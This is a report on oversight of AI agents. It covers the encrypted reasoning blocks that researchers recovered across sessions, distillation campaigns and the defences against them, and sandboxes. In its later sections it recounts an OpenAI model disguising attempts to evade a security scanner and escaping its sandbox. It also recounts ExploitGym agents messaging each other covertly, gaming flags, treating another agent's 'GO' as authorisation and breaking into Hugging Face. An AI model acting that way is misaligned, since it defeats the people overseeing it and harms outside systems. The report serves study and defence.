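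Customers can still observe some things about the reasoning. The API reports how many tokens the reasoning took, and customers can time each response. The length of the encrypted block roughly indicates how long the reasoning was, unless the provider pads it. Customers also receive the answer, any tool calls and any summary the provider offers.

Suppose an agent usually uses 500 reasoning tokens on a routine file edit and one day uses 20,000. The customer can tell from the count that something unusual happened, but not whether the agent met a difficult bug, repeated the same steps or looked for a way past an instruction. Timing is even less informative, since a busy server also slows responses.

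### Blocks that worked for anyone

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that these blocks could be reused in other sessions, by other users, and often with other models from the same provider. This let someone with an ordinary account recover the reasoning inside a block without breaking the encryption, and the researchers did so with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

No provider had published the details of its encryption, but each appeared to encrypt all its blocks with a single key. Portable blocks are useful because a customer can switch models mid-conversation, and a provider can reroute a request, without losing the reasoning so far. Claude Fable 5 was an exception in the July tests, since no other Claude model could use its blocks.

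The researchers couldn't be certain that the text they recovered was exact, because they had no original to compare it with. For most of the 120 programming problems they tested, its length closely matched the token counts that the APIs reported. The recovered text was also more detailed than the providers' summaries.

The privacy findings are more worrying than the copying. Developers often publish logs of their agents' sessions, including the encrypted blocks. From 315,320 blocks in public repositories, the researchers recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, or roughly one item for every 570 blocks. Of these, 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses came from genuine user sessions.

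Some of the personal data had come from the model's memory rather than the user's input. In other cases, developers had cleaned their logs before publishing them but missed secrets in the blocks they couldn't read. The flawed encryption exposed this data, but hiding the reasoning contributed, because the developers were the only people likely to remove a password and they couldn't see it.

An attacker could also hide instructions in a block and put the block in a public log. A developer who reused the log would pass those instructions to an agent without being able to inspect them.

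### Binding a block to its context

The tag on a block showed that the provider had made it, but not that this customer was entitled to use it in this conversation. Authenticated encryption can check both, because the provider can include additional facts when it computes the tag:

tag = MAC(key, ciphertext, account, model, earlier messages)

MAC stands for *message authentication code*, the function that produces the tag. When a block comes back, the provider repeats the calculation with the new request's account, model and messages. If any has changed, the tags differ and the provider refuses the block. Panfilov and colleagues point out that providers could have used this check to limit decryption to the original conversation and model.

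Anthropic has since introduced two such checks, which it describes in *Preserved thinking*, but their coverage is uneven. One requires the system prompt, tools and earlier messages to be the same as when the model wrote the reasoning. The other requires the same account or a linked one, such as another account in the same organisation.

| Claude models | Accounts subject to the context check | Account check |
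|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it finds the most distillation there. That spares established customers some disruption, but anyone distilling through an old account avoids the context check on four of the six models.

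This considerably disrupts some developers' work. Programs commonly shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, or they insert reminders and change tools partway through. Any of these edits now causes an error. A developer can have the affected blocks removed instead, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic offers its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, which solve the problem by moving work from the developer's program to the provider's servers.

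OpenAI made a similar change. Its API automatically drops any reasoning that follows an edited message, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). OpenAI also checks whether the text a model sends to tools contains its reasoning.

None of this removes the blocks that developers have already published. Those blocks remain exposed as long as any model accepts them from other users, so anyone who has shared an agent's logs would be wise to replace the passwords and keys the agent handled.

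### The scale of the copying

Anthropic published the best-known figures in February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily match.

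Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and near-identical prompts sent tens of thousands of times. It linked the campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. The 16 million figure covers the traffic that Anthropic attributed to these campaigns, including coding, tool use and the grading of other models' answers, so it doesn't measure how much reasoning was stolen.

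It's also likely to be too low as a measure of all copying from Claude. CNAS notes that a developer may miss traffic through cloud resellers, and that copiers can spread a campaign over several companies, each of which then sees only part of it.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the performance benefit to Chinese developers as the core question. The number of exchanges doesn't measure that benefit. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and argues that even a third of this would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model.

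This overstates the case. A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as many. The three companies also took unequal shares. DeepSeek made about 1% of the exchanges, so if its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's share, at around 80%, is large enough to matter under any of these estimates. CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside these companies can measure the gain directly, because that would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

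In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported a campaign aimed specifically at hidden reasoning and traced its first activity to early July. The operators had manipulated their interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. This fits the findings of Panfilov and colleagues, in that the encryption held but the service around it exposed the text.

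### What the defences have achieved

Besides checking reasoning blocks, Anthropic uses classifiers to look for extraction attempts and penalises repeated attempts. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that when the classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5 as distillation, the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 and the user is told. OpenAI also uses classifiers and trains its models to resist extraction. It closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares technical signs of an attack with other providers.

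Anthropic and OpenAI both report large improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a fall of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that this is a fall in the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract. OpenAI's figures from November come from attacks it staged itself.

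| Provider | Result | What the provider measured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts | Traffic it attributed to three companies |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Harvested data down by 90 to 99% | Its early estimate of the reasoning tokens that distillers extract |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Success down from 54.0% to 0.2% | Automated attacks, in internal tests, on reasoning from an earlier request |
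| OpenAI, November 2026 | Success down from 22.9% to 0.9% | The same kind of tests, on reasoning from the current request |

OpenAI's headline figure is a 270-fold improvement, from 54.0% to 0.2%, but an attacker can choose the easier target. In the older model, GPT-6 Astra, that was reasoning from an earlier request, at 54.0%, while in GPT-6.2 Astra it is reasoning from the current request, at 0.9%, so the attacker's best success rate fell 60-fold. If each success yields one piece of reasoning, collecting 100,000 pieces once took about 185,000 attempts and now takes about 11 million. An attacker can still get a single piece in fairly few attempts, but collecting a training set would take enough attempts to attract attention.

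The attacks in these tests changed in response to the defences, which makes the tests more realistic than a fixed list of prompts. But real attackers may find methods that OpenAI's automated attackers did not. The two models compared also had different safeguards, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better training from that of the new API rules.

Anthropic's estimate has the advantage of covering real attackers, but it can include only the extraction that Anthropic detects. If some distillers found a method the company hasn't noticed, the estimate would overstate the fall. Others may have moved to a different provider. According to 许, Anthropic warned that one company's defences achieve little if attackers can switch to a less protected model.

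The defences also cost money and inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Since 24 September 2026 it has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. This discourages repeated attempts at extraction. But at a rate just under 0.1%, customers would pay for nearly 10,000 wrongly blocked requests in every 10 million legitimate ones.

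### Showing reasoning that teaches less

A provider could instead show the reasoning but alter it so that a student learns less from it. *Antidistillation sampling* does this while the model is writing. Before software draws the next token, the provider changes each candidate's score:

*z*′ᵢ = *z*ᵢ / *τ* + *λ*Δᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the original score and *τ* is the temperature. Δᵢ is the estimated harm that token *i* would do to a student trained on it, and *λ* sets the weight of this estimate. The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it estimates the harm with its own stand-in student.

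Suppose the three possible next tokens have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the second would be the most harmful to a student model. At a temperature of 1, an adjustment that adds 1 to the second token's score alone raises its probability to about 64%. Where two wordings are equally good, the teacher model's answer is no worse for using the less instructive one. Over thousands of tokens, these small changes are supposed to mislead the student.

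Choosing *λ* is difficult because a small value barely protects the model, while a large one makes the teacher's own answers worse. Other researchers consider that loss of quality too great for practical use. Reinforcement learning might also undo the damage to the student, as it did with some of the defences that Javaheri and colleagues examined. They think defences applied to whole batches of requests could work better.

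Altered reasoning would also be a poor substitute for the original if customers want to use it to check on an agent. Some of the wording would be there to mislead a student model, and customers could not tell which parts.

### What paying users lose

O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning on these grounds. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what happened in a complicated automated task. O'Shei concedes that reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a bad process runs longer before anyone notices, possibly until after the agent has done something destructive.

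An agent might be told to free up disk space without touching live databases. In its reasoning, it might note that it can't tell which of two databases is live, then decide to delete the larger one anyway. The summary of that reasoning might mention only a review of disk usage. The customer would still receive the delete command, and could have set up an approval requirement for it in advance. But the command looks the same whether the agent has checked the database or guessed, and someone who approves dozens of commands an hour will probably let it through.

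OpenAI gave its main answer to this kind of objection in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1. It wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users, because a model trained that way might learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. OpenAI did not want to show users text without that training, and it also listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the reasoning.

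Providers also argue that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. Anthropic gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese developer that it accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. On this view, hiding reasoning reduces what customers can see but helps protect against a wider harm.

These are good reasons not to show raw reasoning to every anonymous account, but they are much less convincing when the customer is an established company whose own agent is working on its own files. The provider may monitor the reasoning, but it doesn't know which database is live. The customer knows and will bear the loss, but it can't read a warning that appears only in the raw reasoning. How much this matters depends on how often raw reasoning reveals problems that the summary and the agent's actions don't, and it is the providers who have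 the data to measure that.

### Access for vetted parties

Providers could show raw reasoning only to selected customers and overseers. Some outside evaluators have already received it. Providers could limit how much of it business customers receive and forbid them by contract from training on it.

Vetting would have to be stricter than in the past. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and a generous access scheme would want to include the same groups.

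A cap on access to reasoning traces is hard to set because the customers with the most agents to supervise would have the strongest case for access and would also be the most attractive targets for theft. A company that reads 50 suspicious traces a week poses little risk. But one that runs 1,000 agent tasks a day, at 20,000 reasoning tokens each, produces 20 million tokens daily. In less than a year, it would accumulate as much text as the estimated fine-tuning dataset for DeepSeek's R1.

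The provider could get round this by running the customer's checks itself. The customer would supply a list of warning signs, such as uncertainty about a database before a deletion, and the provider would search the raw reasoning and return only an alert with a short extract. This resembles Shevlane's proposal that researchers submit code and receive only the results. The arrangement would reveal very little to a copier and would combine the customer's knowledge of its own systems with the provider's access to the reasoning. The customer would still have to trust that the provider had run the checks properly.

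Much of what investigators would need after an accident already exists. A customer that kept its encrypted blocks has an encrypted copy of what the agent wrote, even if the provider has deleted its own. The provider could agree to decrypt the blocks from a single incident for the customer or an investigator, if it still had the key. The provider could use the tag to check that nobody had altered the blocks, but an investigator couldn't use it to confirm that the provider had decrypted them honestly, because checking the tag requires the secret key. The investigator would need to watch the decryption or receive some independent proof of it.

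## Hosted agents and who can see each step

Even complete, readable reasoning would show an investigator only why an agent chose a command, not whether the command ran or what it changed. The investigator would have to get evidence of that from whoever ran the agent's loop, whoever ran its tools and whoever owns the systems it touched, and these may be three different organisations.

### The loop

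A language model on its own can only propose a command, as OpenAI notes in describing its agent service. Another program has to run it. An agent works by repeating a short cycle:

1. A program sends the model the task, a list of tools and the history so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read a file.
3. The tool runs and returns a result.
4. The program adds the result to the history and sends it to the model.
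5. The model proposes another call or, if it has finished, writes its final answer.

Anthropic calls the program that runs this loop the *harness*. Many agents also have a *memory*, a set of notes that carries over from one session to the next. Some can pass part of a job to *sub-agents*, each with its own loop and history.

### Dividing the loop between customer and provider

In a *customer-run* agent, the customer's program runs the loop and the tools, and the provider supplies only the model's replies. OpenAI offers its command-line tool in both this form and a hosted one. The provider still sees most of what happens, because the customer's program must send the model the last result before it can choose the next step. But the provider can't independently verify that a command ran or that the result is genuine.

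The provider may also receive more than the model needs. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* points out that OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building customer-run agents, sends OpenAI a step-by-step record of each run unless the developer changes the setting.

In a *split* arrangement, the provider runs the loop and the customer runs the tools. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a small program, the worker, that the customer installs. The worker collects jobs from a queue at Anthropic, runs each tool call locally and sends back the result. When the agent reads a spreadsheet, the contents it reads therefore go to Anthropic as a tool result. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* advertises that sensitive files and data stay within the customer's "enterprise perimeter", which is accurate for files the agent never opens but not for contents it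 reads. Anthropic also stores the agent's memory.

Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox and, according to its *Security model*, cannot detect malicious software built into it. Anthropic also cannot see what the worker does with a conversation after receiving it.

In a *fully hosted* agent, the provider runs the loop and the tools, and stores the history, sandbox files and outputs. The customer can download the full list of events. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, each sub-agent works in a separate thread that the customer can read. An agent can also write a program, called a workflow, that runs many agents in the background. Workflows start without an approval step. A customer can tell the agent to describe its plan and wait, but nothing enforces that instruction.

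| What there is to see | Customer-run | Split | Fully hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Both parties | Both parties | Both parties |
| Tool calls | Both, but only the customer knows whether they ran | Both, but only the customer knows whether they ran | Both parties |
| Results | Customer in full, provider as far as the customer's program returns them | Customer in full, provider as far as the worker returns them | Both parties |
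| Memory | Customer, and provider when a prompt includes it | Both, with the provider storing it | Both, with the provider storing it |
| Sub-agents | Customer sees how they fit together, provider sees separate conversations | Both, as linked threads | Both, as linked threads |
| Effects on other systems | Customer and the owners of those systems | Customer and the owners of those systems | Customer and the owners of those systems |

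The last row is the same throughout. Even a provider that hosts everything can record that its agent sent an email, but not whether the recipient believed it.

### An agent updates a customer database

Suppose a retailer has a database of 40,000 customers. An employee asks a fully hosted agent to mark as inactive everyone who has bought nothing since the start of 2024, expecting this to affect about 6,000 people. The employee has forgotten about the 900 people who opened accounts this month and haven't bought anything yet, so their purchase dates are blank.

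| Step | Who could notice the error | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee writes the instruction | Retailer | Retailer, by rewording it |
| 2. The agent reads the column names and 50 sample records, some with blank dates | Retailer, or the model itself | Retailer, by interrupting the session |
| 3. The model proposes an update that treats blank dates as old ones | Retailer, if someone reads the command closely | Retailer, by refusing approval, or provider, if its automatic check is on |
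| 4. The database changes 6,900 records and returns that number | Retailer, which expected about 6,000 | Nobody, though the retailer can restore a backup |
| 5. The agent saves the rule in its memory for next month | Retailer or provider, if either reads the memory | Retailer, by correcting the memory |
| 6. Overnight, another program emails all 6,900 people to say their accounts are closing | Retailer and the recipients | Retailer, if it catches the job in time |

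The best chance to prevent the damage is at step 3. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings that customers can choose for a tool: run every call, ask the customer about every call, or have Anthropic's server assess each one. With the last setting, the server can deny a call it rates as high-risk, and the customer's program can't override the denial.

Whether the agent needs approval by default depends on how it reaches the database. Calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, wait for approval unless the customer changes the setting, while calls to the built-in command line run without it. So the same update might or might not need the retailer's approval, depending on a technical choice that the employee who wrote the instruction may know nothing about.

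Anthropic's server would receive the command in time to deny it, but would have no information about what a blank date means at this retailer. The size of the update wouldn't signal a mistake either, since the employee asked to change thousands of records. The retailer knows what a blank date means but may not be watching the commands. If the retailer ran the loop itself, its own program would have to hold the command for approval, because Anthropic could only decline the next request, after the database had changed.

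Many businesses also have another company between them and the model's developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build agents that work on their customer records. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot runs the platform and the business configures the agent. The business can't inspect the model's behaviour, and HubSpot can't foresee every use. Breeze asks for approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent partway through.

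### What a provider could reconstruct after an attack

Gaps in the provider's view matter more in an attack than in an honest mistake, because the attacker hides the purpose of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case in unusual detail. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

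The attackers built a customer-run system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools. The system split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

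Anthropic could reconstruct the order of the attack and the division of labour between Claude and humans from its records. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic also noticed that far more data went into the model than text came out, and inferred that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person.

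Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. It had evidence that the attackers later passed their access to other teams, but no record of those teams' work. Its records were also partly false, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. An investigator who trusted the session log would have counted too many break-ins. Finding the true number required checking what had happened on the victims' systems.

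Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic gave no start date for the operation, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. It says only that the role-play kept the attackers unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, and that the campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

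By 2026, attackers could make the provider's records misleading by using stolen API keys (the secret codes that identify a paying customer). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist, designated GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks that spring. The activist found keys by searching public software packages and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen ones. A program on the activist's side rotated the keys, so the attack traffic mixed with that of the keys' owners.

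Anthropic could still describe how the activist had used Claude to develop and test a new attack on the WordPress publishing system, which succeeded against at least four sites. It counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. Its estimate of the stolen data was much less precise, at 12 to 26 gigabytes. As long as the keys worked, the account records pointed to the wrong people.

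In a separate case in the same report, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. These figures measure how long the misuse lasted, which may differ from how long it took to detect, but they suggest that a stolen identity can remain usable for weeks. A company that leaves a key in published code may therefore appear responsible for an attack that someone else carried out.

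### Tasks split between accounts and companies

Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how they combine agents and steps into an operation, rather than in technical skill. When a customer runs the agent, the provider can't observe orchestration directly. The provider receives separate jobs and has to work out that they belong together.

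An intruder can make an attack harder to detect by dividing it among several AI providers. Suppose one in 10,000 accounts doing security work belongs to an intruder, and an attack consists of five jobs, each ten times as common among intruders as among honest security workers. A provider that observes only one of the jobs should estimate a 0.1% chance that the account belongs to an intruder. If it observes all five and they count as independent evidence, the chance rises to about 91%. If the intruder gives each job to a different provider, each provider's estimate stays at about 0.1%.

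A provider can partly undo the splitting by linking accounts, as Anthropic did with distillers, but it can't link traffic it never receives. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that banned actors increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared meant for other companies' video generators. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model.

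Victims, websites and social networks hold other pieces of the evidence. Anthropic may see an influence campaign while its operators are still planning it, but can't see it once the posts go out, and then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. A social network usually sees only the finished posts. Providers warn each other and the authorities about attacks, but generally after one of them has become suspicious. At 0.1%, none of the five companies in the example would have much reason to contact the others, and sharing every customer's activity before anyone is suspicious would be an enormous intrusion.

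### What developers disclose about their agents

Outsiders who want to know how an agent keeps records, or how to stop it, mostly depend on its developer's documentation. For the latest Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents. Eight of these concerned safety and social impact, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries were empty. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

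| Feature | What the Index found among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Record of actions | 10 show detailed steps with visible reasoning, and 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed tool records |
| Monitoring of usage | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
| Stopping the agent | 20 document a way to pause or stop it, and 4 that run autonomously document none |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 have no documented default |
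| Identification to websites | 7 publish stable identifying details, and 6 imitate ordinary browser traffic |

These figures describe documents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers didn't test the products, so an agent may have a stop button that its documents don't mention. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents, so mistakes that a developer could easily have fixed may remain.

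Good documentation is also weak evidence that an agent is hard to misuse. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and the espionage group used it. The empty fields are more of a problem for ordinary buyers. A retailer choosing an agent for its customer database would want to know about action records and stop controls, but for many business products this information isn't public.

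### Identifiers and activity records

If each organisation has one piece of the record, someone needs a way to match the pieces. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, assesses three measures. *Agent identifiers* show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. *Real-time monitoring* checks activity as it happens, and *activity logs* keep a record for later. Unlike a watermark, which marks only text, images or sound, an identifier also applies when an agent uses an outside tool or service.

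*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an identifier should distinguish each running copy of an agent as well as the product or model. Otherwise, if ten identical sub-agents share a database login, nobody can tell which one made a bad change. It also recommends recording intermediate results and the messages agents send each other, and linking each agent to the person or organisation it acts for.

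In the retailer's case, the database log would then show which session and sub-agent changed the 6,900 records. The retailer could match that entry to the command in the provider's history and to the employee's instruction. Without the identifier, the log might show only that a shared account made the update at 3.14 pm.

An identifier that anyone can type in is easy to forge. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its web requests. The agent attaches a signature to each request that only OpenAI's secret key can produce, and the website checks it with the matching public key, which OpenAI publishes. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who gave the agent its task or whether that person was honest.

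This makes identifiers better suited to accidents than to attacks. The French-speaking activist's requests would have identified the keys' owners. An attacker who runs the tools can also leave the identifier off, and websites can't reject every unsigned request, because ordinary people send those too. Honest developers also have reason to leave it off, because websites can block agents that identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent when visiting Amazon's site.

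### Whether the provider's view is worth the loss of privacy

When a provider fully hosts an agent, instead of leaving the customer to run it, the provider can see which commands actually ran, knows which sub-agents belong to the same job, and can block a dangerous call before it takes effect. All three abilities would have helped against GTG-1002, but that group used a customer-run agent, as other skilled attackers can. Hosting therefore mainly exposes attackers who are careless or lack the skill to build their own system.

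The drawback affects honest customers in every session. The provider's stored history now includes the retailer's 50 sample records. Anthropic's agent service is eligible for zero data retention only when a customer runs all of it on its own infrastructure, and a small company may lack the staff and equipment to do that.

Chan and colleagues also discuss how such measures affect the concentration of power. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If more businesses moved their agents onto those companies' servers, the three companies would hold detailed records of how thousands of other businesses work, including some of their competitors.

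This loss of privacy brings little protection against ordinary errors, and the retailer could get more from an approval step and a log on its own database. Hosting is more useful for detecting misuse, but a provider already receives the tool calls and most of the results when a customer runs the loop itself. The provider could improve its detection considerably by linking related conversations, without storing every customer's files. Hosting makes most sense for customers who would otherwise run an agent with no log and no approval step.

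Customers can also limit what the provider receives in any of the three arrangements. The retailer could replace its general database connection with a narrower tool that accepts a condition and returns only the number of matching records. The provider would then receive the count, 6,900, and no names or addresses. But the model would no longer read the sample records with blank dates, which were what was most likely to make it ask about the new accounts before changing them.

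## Sandboxes and restricted tools

The retailer's narrow database tool limits what its agent can do as well as what the provider receives. A sandbox applies limits to everything an agent works with. For example, a company that asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing program could set six kinds of limit.

| Limit | In the billing example | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent can open the program's folder and nothing else | Reading or deleting unrelated work |
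| Network | It can reach a store of software packages but no other address | Leaking data or attacking other systems |
| Credentials | It has the password to a test database, not the live one | Changing real customers' bills |
| Tools | It can edit files and run tests but can't send email | Contacting people by mistake |
| Time | It stops after two hours | Ever riskier attempts at a task that can't be done |
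| Communication | It can't exchange messages with other agents | Agents combining what each has found |

Restricting what an agent can do doesn't necessarily record what it does. If a sandbox blocks the internet but keeps no log, nobody learns that the agent spent an hour trying to reach a live database. A company can also give an agent free access to everything and log each command, then later read exactly how the agent deleted a set of bills. An agent may be able to change a log kept inside its own sandbox, so the log's location matters too.

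### Who sets the limits

A customer that uses its own sandbox, or rents one from another company, chooses the limits. The New Claw Times reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents worked with eight sandbox suppliers. When the AI provider hosts the sandbox, the provider sets the outer limits and the customer can usually narrow them.

An *evaluation sandbox* is for testing what a model can do, and often what it could do if misused. Testers may switch off the filters that customers' requests pass through, since a blocked request would hide the ability they want to measure. The sandbox then has to contain a model with fewer other restraints than any customer's version.

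### Allowlists and approval prompts

An *allowlist* lists the addresses or commands an agent may use and blocks the rest. It is stricter than a list of banned items, which lets through anything its author forgot to include. But a permitted service can have connections of its own. If the billing agent can reach only the package store, but the store can reach the internet, the company is relying on the store to reject any request that isn't for a package.

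Approval prompts, like the one that could have stopped the retailer's database update, work only if someone reads them. There seems to be no good public measurement of how often people approve a step without reading it. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that people aren't reading, because most requests may be harmless. A company could test its own staff by planting a few obviously wrong requests and counting how many they approve. The workload alone gives some reason to worry, since someone who gets 200 requests a day and spends 20 seconds on each will spend more than an hour a day on approvals.

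OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model that the company's staff used internally for very long tasks. When a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, the model disguised its next attempt so that the scanner would miss it. Another time, staff told the model to post results only to Slack, their internal chat service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

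OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result the user would never have approved. It paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence and can stop the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier problem tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity.

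### How agents under test attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation sandbox broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

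OpenAI ran each test in its own isolated container to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited addresses, and network activity that staff couldn't trace to a particular model. It also intended these agents to work alone. But the agents needed to install software, so they could all reach a package store that OpenAI hosted, and the store could reach the internet to fetch packages. The agents used the store to leave each other messages, and used previously unknown flaws in it to get onto the internet.

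Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

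However, the agents expected, based on the published description of the test, that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports OpenAI's count of about 17,600 actions, and that the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other public services.

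They also took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. The customer's application did not require a login. Modal's own isolation held, but it could not prevent access through the open application.

Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. An approval step is of little use if an agent will accept approval from anyone. One agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation.

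### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises. But its staff and monitoring tools had picked up several earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered |
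| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | The package store failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | Took the store offline, revoked credentials, added restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
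| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Stopped the tests and, on the second day, connected them to the break-in |

By the time OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face had told users in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. The two companies confirmed the link by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

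OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI had improved its review monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar incident.

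An earlier alert might not have been enough, because the test continued even after responders correctly identified it and the message board on 27 June. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has since set out a new rule. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The responders in June could not have established that, because the alert was real. The wider monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, while the pause rule addresses the mistake made in June, which was letting the test continue.

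### What the records later showed

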